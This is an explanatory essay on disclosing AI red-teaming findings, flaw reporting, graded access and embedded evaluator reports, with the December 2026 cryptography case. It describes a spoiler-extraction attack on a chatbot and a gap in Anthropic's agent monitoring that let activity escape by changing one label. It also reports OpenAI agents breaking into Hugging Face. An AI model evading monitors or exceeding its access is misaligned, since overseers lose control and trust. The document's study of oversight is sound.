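# Who should see AI red-teaming results, and whether the public should be able to file reports

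## What red-teaming produces and who could be shown it

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its flaws can be found and fixed. The red team can be people or programs. All the major developers of AI models say they do some red-teaming, and governments, universities and campaign groups do it too. The results help people repair a system or decide whether to trust it, but some of the same information would help people abuse it. Specialists therefore disagree about who should receive the results. They also disagree about whether members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups (organisations that monitor companies on the public's behalf) should have a formal channel for reporting flaws they find.

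*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer-security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to break into a particular network, and AI developers took it from them.

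In a typical AI red-teaming exercise, a tester receives a description of what a model should not do, writes a prompt meant to make the model do it, reads the answer, and changes the prompt. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's online-safety regulator, divides the work into four steps: assembling the team and setting its objectives, attacking the model, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings and perhaps publishing them. The tester may play a criminal, or an ordinary user who comes across something harmful while asking for health tips. Some teams have a second AI model write the prompts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the harmful result.

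A benchmark puts the same fixed list of questions to every model, so anyone can compare the scores. Red teams write their attacks for one system and adjust them as they go, and Ofcom warns that the results of two exercises are hard to compare, even when the same company ran both. An attack success rate of 5% for one model and 20% for another therefore doesn't show that the first is safer.

Red-teaming also differs from an audit, which checks a system or a company against agreed criteria and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that people who treat red-teaming as an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but never that there are none. Red-teaming results describe one version of a model under particular conditions.

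### What an exercise leaves behind

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that recommends novels, with instructions never to give away an ending. A tester discovers that the chatbot gives endings away when asked for a reading-group quiz with answers. That discovery, with the evidence for it, is one finding. The shop could write it down at six levels of detail, ordered roughly from most to least sensitive. The last is the system card, the safety document a developer publishes about a model.

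| Layer | How it reads for the bookshop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Attack prompts and transcripts | The quiz request word for word, with the reply that names the murderer |
| Method | Three testers worked for two days on 40 crime novels, with instructions to try indirect requests |
| Success rates | Quiz requests drew out the ending for 31 of the 40 novels, direct questions for 2 |
| List of flaws | The chatbot gives away endings when a request looks like teaching material |
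| Fixes | A new filter compares each reply with a stored plot summary; quiz requests now work for 3 novels of 40 |
| Summary in the system card | "We tested the chatbot for spoilers before launch and strengthened its safeguards" |

Anyone can paste the prompt from the top row into the chatbot, while the bottom row contains nothing that a reader could use or check.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for the design of system cards, draws a similar line. Evaluation methods and high-level hazards would be public, while red-team prompts, filter thresholds and recipes for bypassing safeguards would go only to trusted channels. The order is only approximate, since filter thresholds are part of the fixes. If the bookshop announced how closely a reply must match the plot summary before the filter blocks it, readers could word their requests to stay just under the limit. The list of flaws can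 also reveal more than its place in the order suggests, since a patient reader of that one line about teaching material would probably think of the quiz.

### Who could use the results

The developer's engineers need the full results, including the prompts, because they have to reproduce a failure before they can fix it. Senior managers and the board have less use for the prompts. To decide whether to release the model, they need the attack's success rate before and after the fix and a rough idea of how bad the harm would be. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of cancelling a release.

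Red-teaming results could also go to other developers, because some attacks that work on one company's model also work on others. A rival that had the prompt could test its own model within hours. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers a shared flaw has to notify each affected company separately.

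Governments could use findings to prepare for emergencies and to check whether their rules work. California's legislature gave similar reasons when it passed SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. Vetted researchers (outsiders approved by a developer or a public body) could repeat an attack to check whether the claimed fix works. They would need the prompts and the method.

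Business customers often build products on another company's model. Ofcom describes a fictional case in which a social media service used mainly by children plans to add a chatbot built on such a model. Its testers first ask the model's developer which weaknesses earlier evaluations found. They then run 10,000 prompts about eating disorders and find that the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text. The service adds filters, delays the launch until they are in place, and sends its report to the developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders. Few discussions of disclosure mention such groups as an audience, but they could warn the people they help and may know coded terms that the testers did not think to try.

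The public could use findings to choose between products, and journalists could compare a company's claims with its results. Ofcom recommends that evaluators share results "as widely as possible", including with end users. But the public also includes people who want to misuse the model, which is why arguments for secrecy focus on this audience and on the prompts and transcripts.

### What developers have reported

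In 2024 Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news stories for what companies had disclosed about their red-teaming. They found six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference that covered models from several companies. There was no common standard for reporting, and outsiders could read specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. For one of those three, an early exercise, Anthropic released a full dataset of 38,961 attacks to help others test their own models. The remaining exercises concerned publicly available models or national security, and the organisers kept the details private because they considered them too sensitive.

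Developers were inconsistent in disclosing even harmless details. They usually gave the hourly pay of crowdworkers but not the cost of expert teams, and none disclosed the full cost of an exercise, although that figure would not help an attacker. They often left out descriptions of the fixes too. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. Six cases is a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues did not present it as representative. It may well make the industry look better than it is, since it could not include exercises that companies never mentioned.

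Their remedy was a set of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Two concern disclosure. The first is "Who will have access to those reports? When and why?" The second allows a team to withhold or delay details but requires it to justify doing so. Separately, they proposed that every report include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its own goals, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. The minimum doesn't include working attack prompts, so a developer could meet it without publishing anything from the top row of the table. They also wanted reports to name the important risks that a team knowingly left untested.

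Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the survey, took these questions to a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2024, held to help the US standards agency NIST write guidelines for red-teaming. Carnegie Mellon's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records her version, which adds the question of who can verify the reports. Policy experts at the workshop also recommended a body for reporting AI problems, modeled on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which coordinates responses to software flaws.

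### What has changed since 2024

California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy the requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of certain risk assessments, according to a digest of the bill by the news organisation CalMatters.

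Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that under similar duties in the European Union's AI Act, companies send the information directly to regulators. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, one accepted way of complying with the Act, give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, according to law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's law therefore gives the public a summary, while the AI Office may hold a fuller account that the public never sees.

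Companies had been voluntarily disclosing less before these duties took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report more on capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published list of risks may invite lawsuits. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, but the researchers had also rewritten many of the indicators and changed the group of companies, so the drop does not reflect changes in company behaviour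 alone.

Red-teaming results can depend on how the instructions are worded. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some came with the full instructions given to the testers or programs, some organisers withheld the instructions to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing any instructions. The team then rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, varying the type of harm and how precisely they named it. The same automated attacker, with the same settings, followed each version against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Success rates varied with the wording. For instance, instructions that included examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer.

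They conclude that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind them. This is true of success rates, so a developer who publishes the third row of the table without the second tells readers very little. But it is too strong for a transcript, which shows that a model produced a harmful answer regardless of the tester's instructions.

The 2024 questions about audience now also appear in reporting templates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has evaluators give a timeline from test to release, list which audiences received results at each stage, and explain how they weighed openness against misuse. Practice lags behind these templates, even in one of the more open arrangements so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to nonpublic information and let it publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval. But *Embedded Assessments for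 Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot ask the reasons for the unmarked ones.

### Findings, flaw reports and incidents

A finding is something a red team discovers by looking for it. A flaw report is a structured account of a weakness, and anyone can write one. If a customer of the bookshop asks for a quiz, learns who the murderer is, and writes to the shop with the wording she used and the date, she has filed a flaw report. An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm, in this case by spoiling a novel for a reader. The same weakness can lead to all three, and it can cause an incident before anyone has reported it.

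Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm. Existing reporting systems are often narrower. Of the 12 they surveyed, Google's programme takes vulnerabilities and the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes security incidents, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. The EU rules that BCLP summarises also distinguish actual harm from possible harm. A developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a red team discovers how a model could cause such a disruption, neither deadline applies, because nothing has happened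 yet.

Who may read findings is therefore a separate question from who may submit flaw reports. A developer could publish every transcript but give customers no way to report a flaw, or it could accept reports from anyone and never tell anybody, including the senders, what it learned from them.

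## The case for restricting findings and the case for publishing them

Most people on both sides accept that developers should publish some account of their testing and can keep working attack prompts private. They disagree about whether developers should also publish their methods, success rates, and the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe. In December 2026 two developers and the US government had to decide how much to reveal about some unusually sensitive findings, and the reaction included many of the arguments on both sides.

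### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a bank login or a private message unreadable to outsiders. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

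The government had issued its own warning three days earlier. The NSA, the US agency that both breaks codes and protects secret government systems, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reported in Newsweek, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected, but that eight large technology companies backed its call to upgrade. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the newer standards do not share the weaknesses.

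A red team usually finds a flaw in a model, which the developer then repairs. In this case, the tests showed what the models could do, and the flaw was in mathematics that no company owns. Everyone who relies on the affected algorithms therefore has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI know the details, but still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems off those algorithms.

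### Why developers and governments restrict findings

Anyone who has a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it, even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, describes the worry that published results will give attackers a "blueprint for exploitation", and notes that this is a reason for limits on releasing red-team data. Lee compares the problem to one in biology. Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab describes the open sharing of hazardous research as a "tragedy of the commons", where each person gains from an action that harms the group. Scientists get credit for publishing dangerous methods that put everyone at risk.

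In the cryptography case, the companies withheld even the names of the algorithms. They did not explain why, but a name would have told other mathematicians where to look and removed the main risk of such a search, which is that there is nothing to find. The official advice may have given some of this away, because a warning specific enough for defenders to act on also narrows the search for attackers. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. Valsorda inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer.

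The case for secrecy is stronger when a fix will take a long time. The bookshop in the earlier example could add its spoiler filter quickly, although quiz requests still worked for 3 of 40 novels afterwards. Replacing an algorithm that runs in millions of devices takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act", but publishing the methods could shorten that time.

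A developer that publishes a flaw can also expose companies that had no say in the decision. If an attack on one model works on others, the developer that found it may have fixed its own product before publishing, while its competitors learn of the problem only when attackers do. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive flaw reports don't pass them on by default, so those competitors may have had no warning. One developer's willingness to publish therefore doesn't settle whether a flaw that affects other companies' models should be public.

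Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share all its safety information because some "could be useful to malicious actors" and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A full explanation of why an attack worked might describe the training data, the design of a filter or the system that monitors users, and a rival could copy any of these without paying for the research. Even committed supporters of publication usually accept this point, within limits.

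The risk of lawsuits is a less straightforward reason to restrict findings. A published finding proves that the company knew about a flaw, and Wan and colleagues suggested that a public list of risks may invite lawsuits. A developer that fears this can test less or record less, and a duty to publish would then leave everyone knowing less, including the engineers who have to fix the model. There is some evidence that fear of exposure discourages testing, at least by outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that few companies enable outside researchers to test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". But courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so keeping a finding from the public only partly protects the company. The risk of lawsuits is therefore almost as much a reason not to record findings as not to publish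 them, and few people would accept it as a reason for developers to keep no records.

Finally, raw results can mislead people who lack the context to read them. Soghoian describes how the security writer Bruce Schneier relayed a source's claim that a widely used algorithm was "broken", with the caution that cryptographers define the word differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack beats the expected effort, even if the attack is impractical. Investors had little information in the first week of December. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and that a US official felt it necessary to say "People don't need to hoard food."

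Soghoian blames the same panic on secrecy. NIST, which sets the civilian cryptography standards, named no algorithms in its only statement. He understands that the experts who knew more were sworn to silence and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. The public had only hints and guesses, and he worries that organisations will now rush an upgrade that needed years of planning and take important systems down. The events of that week fit either explanation, because nobody knows how people would have reacted to a full account.

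### What Anthropic published in 2022 and what it publishes now

Anthropic weighed many of these arguments four years earlier and chose to publish. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold short conversations with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". The assistant ran on models of three sizes with different safety measures, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. They picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end. They made 38,961 attacks, often trying to draw out discrimination, hate speech or talk of violence.

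Before releasing the attacks, the researchers listed reasons for and against doing so. They wanted to strengthen a norm of sharing red-teaming lessons, so that others could learn about failures and fix them faster. Other researchers could use the data to build filters for harmful text or to automate red-teaming, and an earlier, smaller dataset of the same kind had already proved useful. Few others could afford to collect so much data, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

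On the other side, somebody could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model. This was a realistic worry, since earlier that year an independent researcher had trained a model on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and put it online. The transcripts might also reveal unknown weaknesses in systems already in use, upset readers, or contain personal details that a filter had missed. The researchers' last concern was that people could pick out the nastiest examples and cause Anthropic "negative press". Negative press would hurt only the company, so it should carry little weight in deciding what developers owe the public.

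Anthropic researchers released the attack data from "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" (2022) because they thought the benefit to research probably outweighed the harm. They had consulted academics and one person from each of three other companies, who mostly favoured release. But they felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and had probably missed the views of other disciplines and the public. They would have preferred to use a neutral forum. They wrote that most organisations that red-team their systems have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because the data are offensive and may embarrass the company or expose sensitive details. They expected this problem to get worse as models became more capable and the harms more serious.

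The release was generous but incomplete, and it needed careful reading. Anthropic's staff had found successful attacks that are missing from the dataset and described only briefly in the paper, including some in which they asked the model to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but when three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, the reviewers and crowdworkers often disagreed. A newspaper that reported the 35% figure without mentioning this disagreement would have misled its readers, as advocates of restriction fear, though in this case the same paper included the details needed to correct the mistake.

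The case is also a limited precedent for today's hardest decisions. The researchers did not know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge a reply about explosives or drug synthesis. Most of what they released was offensive text, which can hurt people but rarely gives anyone a new ability to hurt others. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so publishing conversations with them was less dangerous.

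Anthropic now seems to decide case by case. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 it reported risk evaluations at release, but not in a form that outsiders could repeat. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Soghoian reports that on 30 November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and that outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Five days later the company joined OpenAI in withholding weaknesses that did affect cryptography in use.

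These decisions fit the rule of publishing a result if it leaves the cryptography in use secure and otherwise holding it back. The rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check how a company applies it to a finding they have never seen. For evidence about its own models, Anthropic relies more on evaluators. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Readers in 2026 will often have to start from an evaluator's report instead of downloading the attacks and judging for themselves, as they could in 2022.

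### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, discusses how much such a report should contain. She is concerned with loss-of-control risk, the possibility that AI systems will act against human direction in ways people can't reverse. She first points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

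Developers and politicians have proposed that outside evaluators verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She argues that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards that apply to everyone, including companies in other countries. But people cannot agree on standards until they know how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and how well those efforts work. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence, and to publish as much of the basis for their conclusions as possible. She calls this "evidence transparency".

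If the evidence were published, readers could judge difficult scientific questions for themselves rather than rely on the evaluators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying.

The first benefit Cotra lists is that companies would learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange details in private, and attempts to set up private sharing programmes have run into trouble. In practice, researchers learn about another company's safety methods from its public papers and system cards, which often leave out the details needed to copy a method. The trade-secrets argument objects to this copying because a developer that paid for a good monitoring system loses an advantage when its rivals adopt it. But the copying also makes people who use the rivals' models safer. Whether the loss matters more depends on whether one takes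 the view of a shareholder or the public, and on whether the developer would still build the system if it had to share it.

Publication would also help scientists outside the companies contribute to discussions of standards, since they now know too little to contribute much. Cotra expects them to bring fresh ideas and, more importantly, different incentives. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain less than company employees from faster development. She thinks their help would lead to standards with very different trade-offs between safety and speed.

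The last benefit Cotra describes is that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If a team spends a month inside a company and reports only a one-line verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well. Requiring teams to explain their evidence and methods lets other scientists identify the rigorous ones and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This is also a reason to doubt reassuring conclusions from Cotra's own employer when they come without evidence.

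Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to remove some intellectual property and will not have time to document everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code it used. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. Her argument therefore does little to weaken the case for keeping attack recipes private. It applies to the methods and success rates in the middle of the bookshop's table, which tell readers much more than the system card does and usually help an attacker less than a working prompt.

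The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter, similarly asks companies to let evaluators publish both findings and evidence. Its more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, would allow only temporary redactions for a short list of reasons, including security and intellectual property.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the group's plan for a US-China agreement that would let anyone see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. Each side could then object to research it considered dangerous and try to negotiate a ban. The plan makes no allowance for the kind of trade secrets companies now protect, so governments would have to change how the whole industry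 works.

### Accountability and the right to know

Cotra writes mainly about what scientists need, while researchers at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, start from the fact that developers present red-teaming as a reason to trust their products. Friedler, Singh and colleagues point out in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that a red team can assess a system only on the tests it tries. A company that announces "we red-teamed this model" without describing the tests is asking readers to treat the exercise as a seal of approval, which red-teaming can't provide. Disclosure lets readers see what the tests covered and lets other groups learn from the problems found. Organizers of a closed exercise also need to take extra care to include people far enough from the system's creators to notice failures the creators didn't expect.

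The Data & Society team watched the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,200 people tested eight models against 21 tasks. In over a thousand submissions, participants got a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The team thought this degree of openness, unusual in computer security, might be a useful new norm for AI. But the organisers had fixed the tasks in advance, so even though the event was public, it could not reveal types of failure that nobody had thought of.

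Accountability also requires someone to check that a developer fixed what its red team found. Friedler and colleagues want companies to commit staff and money to repairs before testing starts. If the findings stay private, a developer can announce the exercise and ignore the results without consequence. Stanford HAI complained in 2025 that developers used internal red-teaming to advertise their models' safety, but neither the government nor independent researchers could validate it because companies did not release evaluations that others could repeat.

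However, a developer that searches hard will find more flaws than one that barely looks, so a journalist who counts published flaws will make the careful company look worse. Publication would reward careful testing only if readers could see how much effort went into the search as well as the results. That supports publishing more context, but a rule requiring only a list of flaws could do harm.

Another argument for publication is that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it, whether or not publication makes anyone safer, just as patients are entitled to hear about the risks of an operation even when the surgeon's advice would be the same either way. Soghoian comes close to this position when he asks who gets to tell people that their encryption is broken. He argues that decisions to keep a vulnerability secret should involve people outside the intelligence agencies, because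 the consequences reach far beyond those agencies.

The entitlement covers the existence of the risk, its rough size and what people can do about it, but doesn't obviously extend to instructions for causing the harm. A parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot needs to know that it sometimes encourages eating disorders, but not the wording that most reliably makes it do so. In the cryptography case the two are harder to separate, because knowing which algorithm is weak would help an organisation decide which of its systems to replace first and would also help an attacker choose a target.

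### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about how much publication helps attackers. Both sides can agree that it helps them somewhat and still disagree about whether to publish, because publication helps defenders too. The choice can be close. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would find a weak algorithm on their own in twelve months, but in three if its name were published, and that organisations need eighteen months to replace it after a vague warning, but only ten if they know what to replace. If the name is kept secret, attackers can exploit the weakness for six months, from month twelve to month eighteen. If it is published, they have seven months, from month three to month ten, so secrecy is slightly better. But if attackers would have needed only six months on their own, secrecy gives them twelve months to exploit the weakness, while publication still gives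 them seven.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how close others are to the same discovery. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they add that there are also labs outside the US. They use this point to defend doing the research, but it also weakens the case for prolonged secrecy, because keeping a finding secret gives defenders little time if others will soon discover it.

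The sides also disagree about whether the people who hold findings will use them well. Supporters of restriction can point out that the companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, that the government called for upgrades, and that both companies sped up their own. Critics reply that the holders often have reasons to do nothing, some of which Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022. Governments have other reasons. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpublished weaknesses can help it break in. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He offers no evidence that it did, and notes that only people with access to classified information could answer. Critics see this secrecy as part of the problem, because the public cannot judge how well someone has used a finding it does not know exists.

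The remaining disagreement is over whether vetted readers can stand in for the public. Anthropic proposes that they can to a large extent, with evaluators seeing what the company cannot publish and then sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw any authority METR has there. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter are much friendlier to the arrangement, but they also want evaluators inside companies to add to public transparency, not replace it. Government experts may not fill the gap. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, Cotra doubts that small agencies could interpret the evidence quickly enough or create the shared public understanding needed to raise an alarm.

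Vetted readers have a clear advantage in expertise. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July attacks, explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, like the one on AES, often need human experts even when a computer has checked the proof, because someone has to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. Publishing such a result to millions of people adds only a handful who can assess it. Advocates of restriction conclude that a developer could invite those few instead. Advocates of publication answer that nobody knows beforehand who they are, and that a developer choosing its own readers may leave out the one most likely to find a mistake.

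## Graded access and the rules it needs

Graded access is meant to prevent a developer from seeing a finding first and then sharing it only with the readers least likely to cause trouble. Companies, evaluators and officials agree beforehand which audiences will receive which details, and they apply the same rules whether a result is welcome or embarrassing. Under such rules, the bookshop in the earlier example would always give its engineers the quiz request that worked, other shops using the same chatbot a description of the weakness, and customers the success rates before and after the fix.

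The main reason to grade access is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the material. Suppose each person with a working attack prompt has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for 5 people and 87% for 200. A developer can therefore give the prompt to the few people who have to reproduce the attack, but not to everyone with an interest in the result.

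People who favour restriction object that graded access leaks too much, because each audience's version reveals something about the fuller version above it. Filippo Valsorda, for example, used official advice to guess at the secret cryptography findings. Sharing also carries a legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that courts may be able to demand incident reports and board minutes once a developer has shared them. One reply is to have evaluators work in the company's offices, on its laptops, and take no copies away. This protects prompts and transcripts fairly well, but a useful public warning will still contain hints about the findings.

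People who favour publication object that graded access is too secretive. Those who receive the most detail can lose their access, so they have a reason to keep quiet. A developer that sorts the material can also restrict the methods and success rates that outside scientists need. Supporters of graded access reply that rules can prevent these problems if they are in writing, if someone other than the developer controls the text of the public report, and if readers can see where anything was removed. Several groups have tried to write such rules.

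### Four levels of public disclosure

In September 2026 GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper about evaluations in which outsiders work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Two had already taken place. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* assumes that evaluators always give the developer their full findings in private, and distinguishes four levels of disclosure to everyone else.

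At the lowest level of access, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. This level best protects trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws, and a nervous developer might accept it when it would refuse anything more. The developer can still fix the problems the evaluators found, but nobody outside can press it to do so or judge the evaluators' work.

At the next level, evaluators announce that a review took place and give its purpose and dates, but none of the findings. The public learns that outsiders conducted a review, and the developer risks very little. The GovAI team worries that readers will take the announcement as evidence of good practice, as they may when a company advertises that it has "red-teamed" a model.

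A summary report adds the main findings, the recommendations, the access the evaluators had and the limits of their work. It could include a standard rating to help readers compare companies. A summary takes less time to write and check for secrets than a full report, but readers can't examine the evidence. The developer and the evaluators may also disagree about what belongs in it. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it revealed an important weakness.

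A detailed report also gives the methods, evidence and reasoning. According to METR's account of its work at Anthropic, the company's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. Changing a single setting altered the label, and the agent's activity then escaped monitoring entirely. A summary might have said only that the monitoring had gaps, but the detail lets engineers at another company check whether their own monitors rely on a label that an agent could change. However, somebody could exploit such detail before a fix, the developer and evaluator need longer to agree on the text, and developers may be less willing to give evaluators access.

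The GovAI team recommends detailed reports at least every three months. Each would cover the scope of the assessment, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. Companies change their internal models and safeguards so quickly that an older report may describe a system that no longer exists. The interval also matches California's default schedule for sending summaries of certain risk assessments to the state.

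They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst. The team concludes that guarantees against blocking matter more than longer reports. This seems right, because a long report doesn't help the public if the developer can block it.

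### Raising an alarm between reports

Evaluators may find a serious flaw the day after a quarterly report comes out, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares four ways of getting someone to act on the flaw.

One option is to have no formal procedure and rely on the developer to respond. METR seems to have worked this way on its first visit to Anthropic. This was enough in at least one case, when Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored. But METR's public report describes no procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

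One option is to require evaluators to take their findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who then answers for the company's response. This is easy to set up and stops findings from staying with the team whose work is criticised. However, the employee may want to play down bad news or may lack the authority to force an expensive change.

Evaluators could also go to an independent oversight body, such as the company's board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members may be able to overrule managers, but this helps only if they are independent enough to do so.

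Finally, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, which may have legal powers to investigate or order repairs. This option carries the greatest legal and reputational risk for developers, and while assessments remain voluntary, they can avoid it by refusing to be assessed.

The GovAI team recommends raising concerns first with the senior employee, then with the board if they are serious or unresolved, and with government only in particularly serious cases where the company's own procedures have failed. The team does not specify what should trigger each step. This is a significant gap, because managers can keep describing a problem as nearly resolved. An agreement could close the gap with a deadline, such as requiring that any serious flaw still open after 30 days go to the board. Evaluators who visit only occasionally would also need a way to learn between visits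 whether the developer had fixed the flaw.

### The redaction rule

The developer's right to remove material before publication largely determines how much the public learns from a detailed report. The GovAI design resembles a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

1. The evaluators write the report and show it to the developer.
2. The developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request removals.
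3. It may remove material that is sensitive for security, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. It may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
4. The evaluators keep editorial control over the report, and they can publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings.
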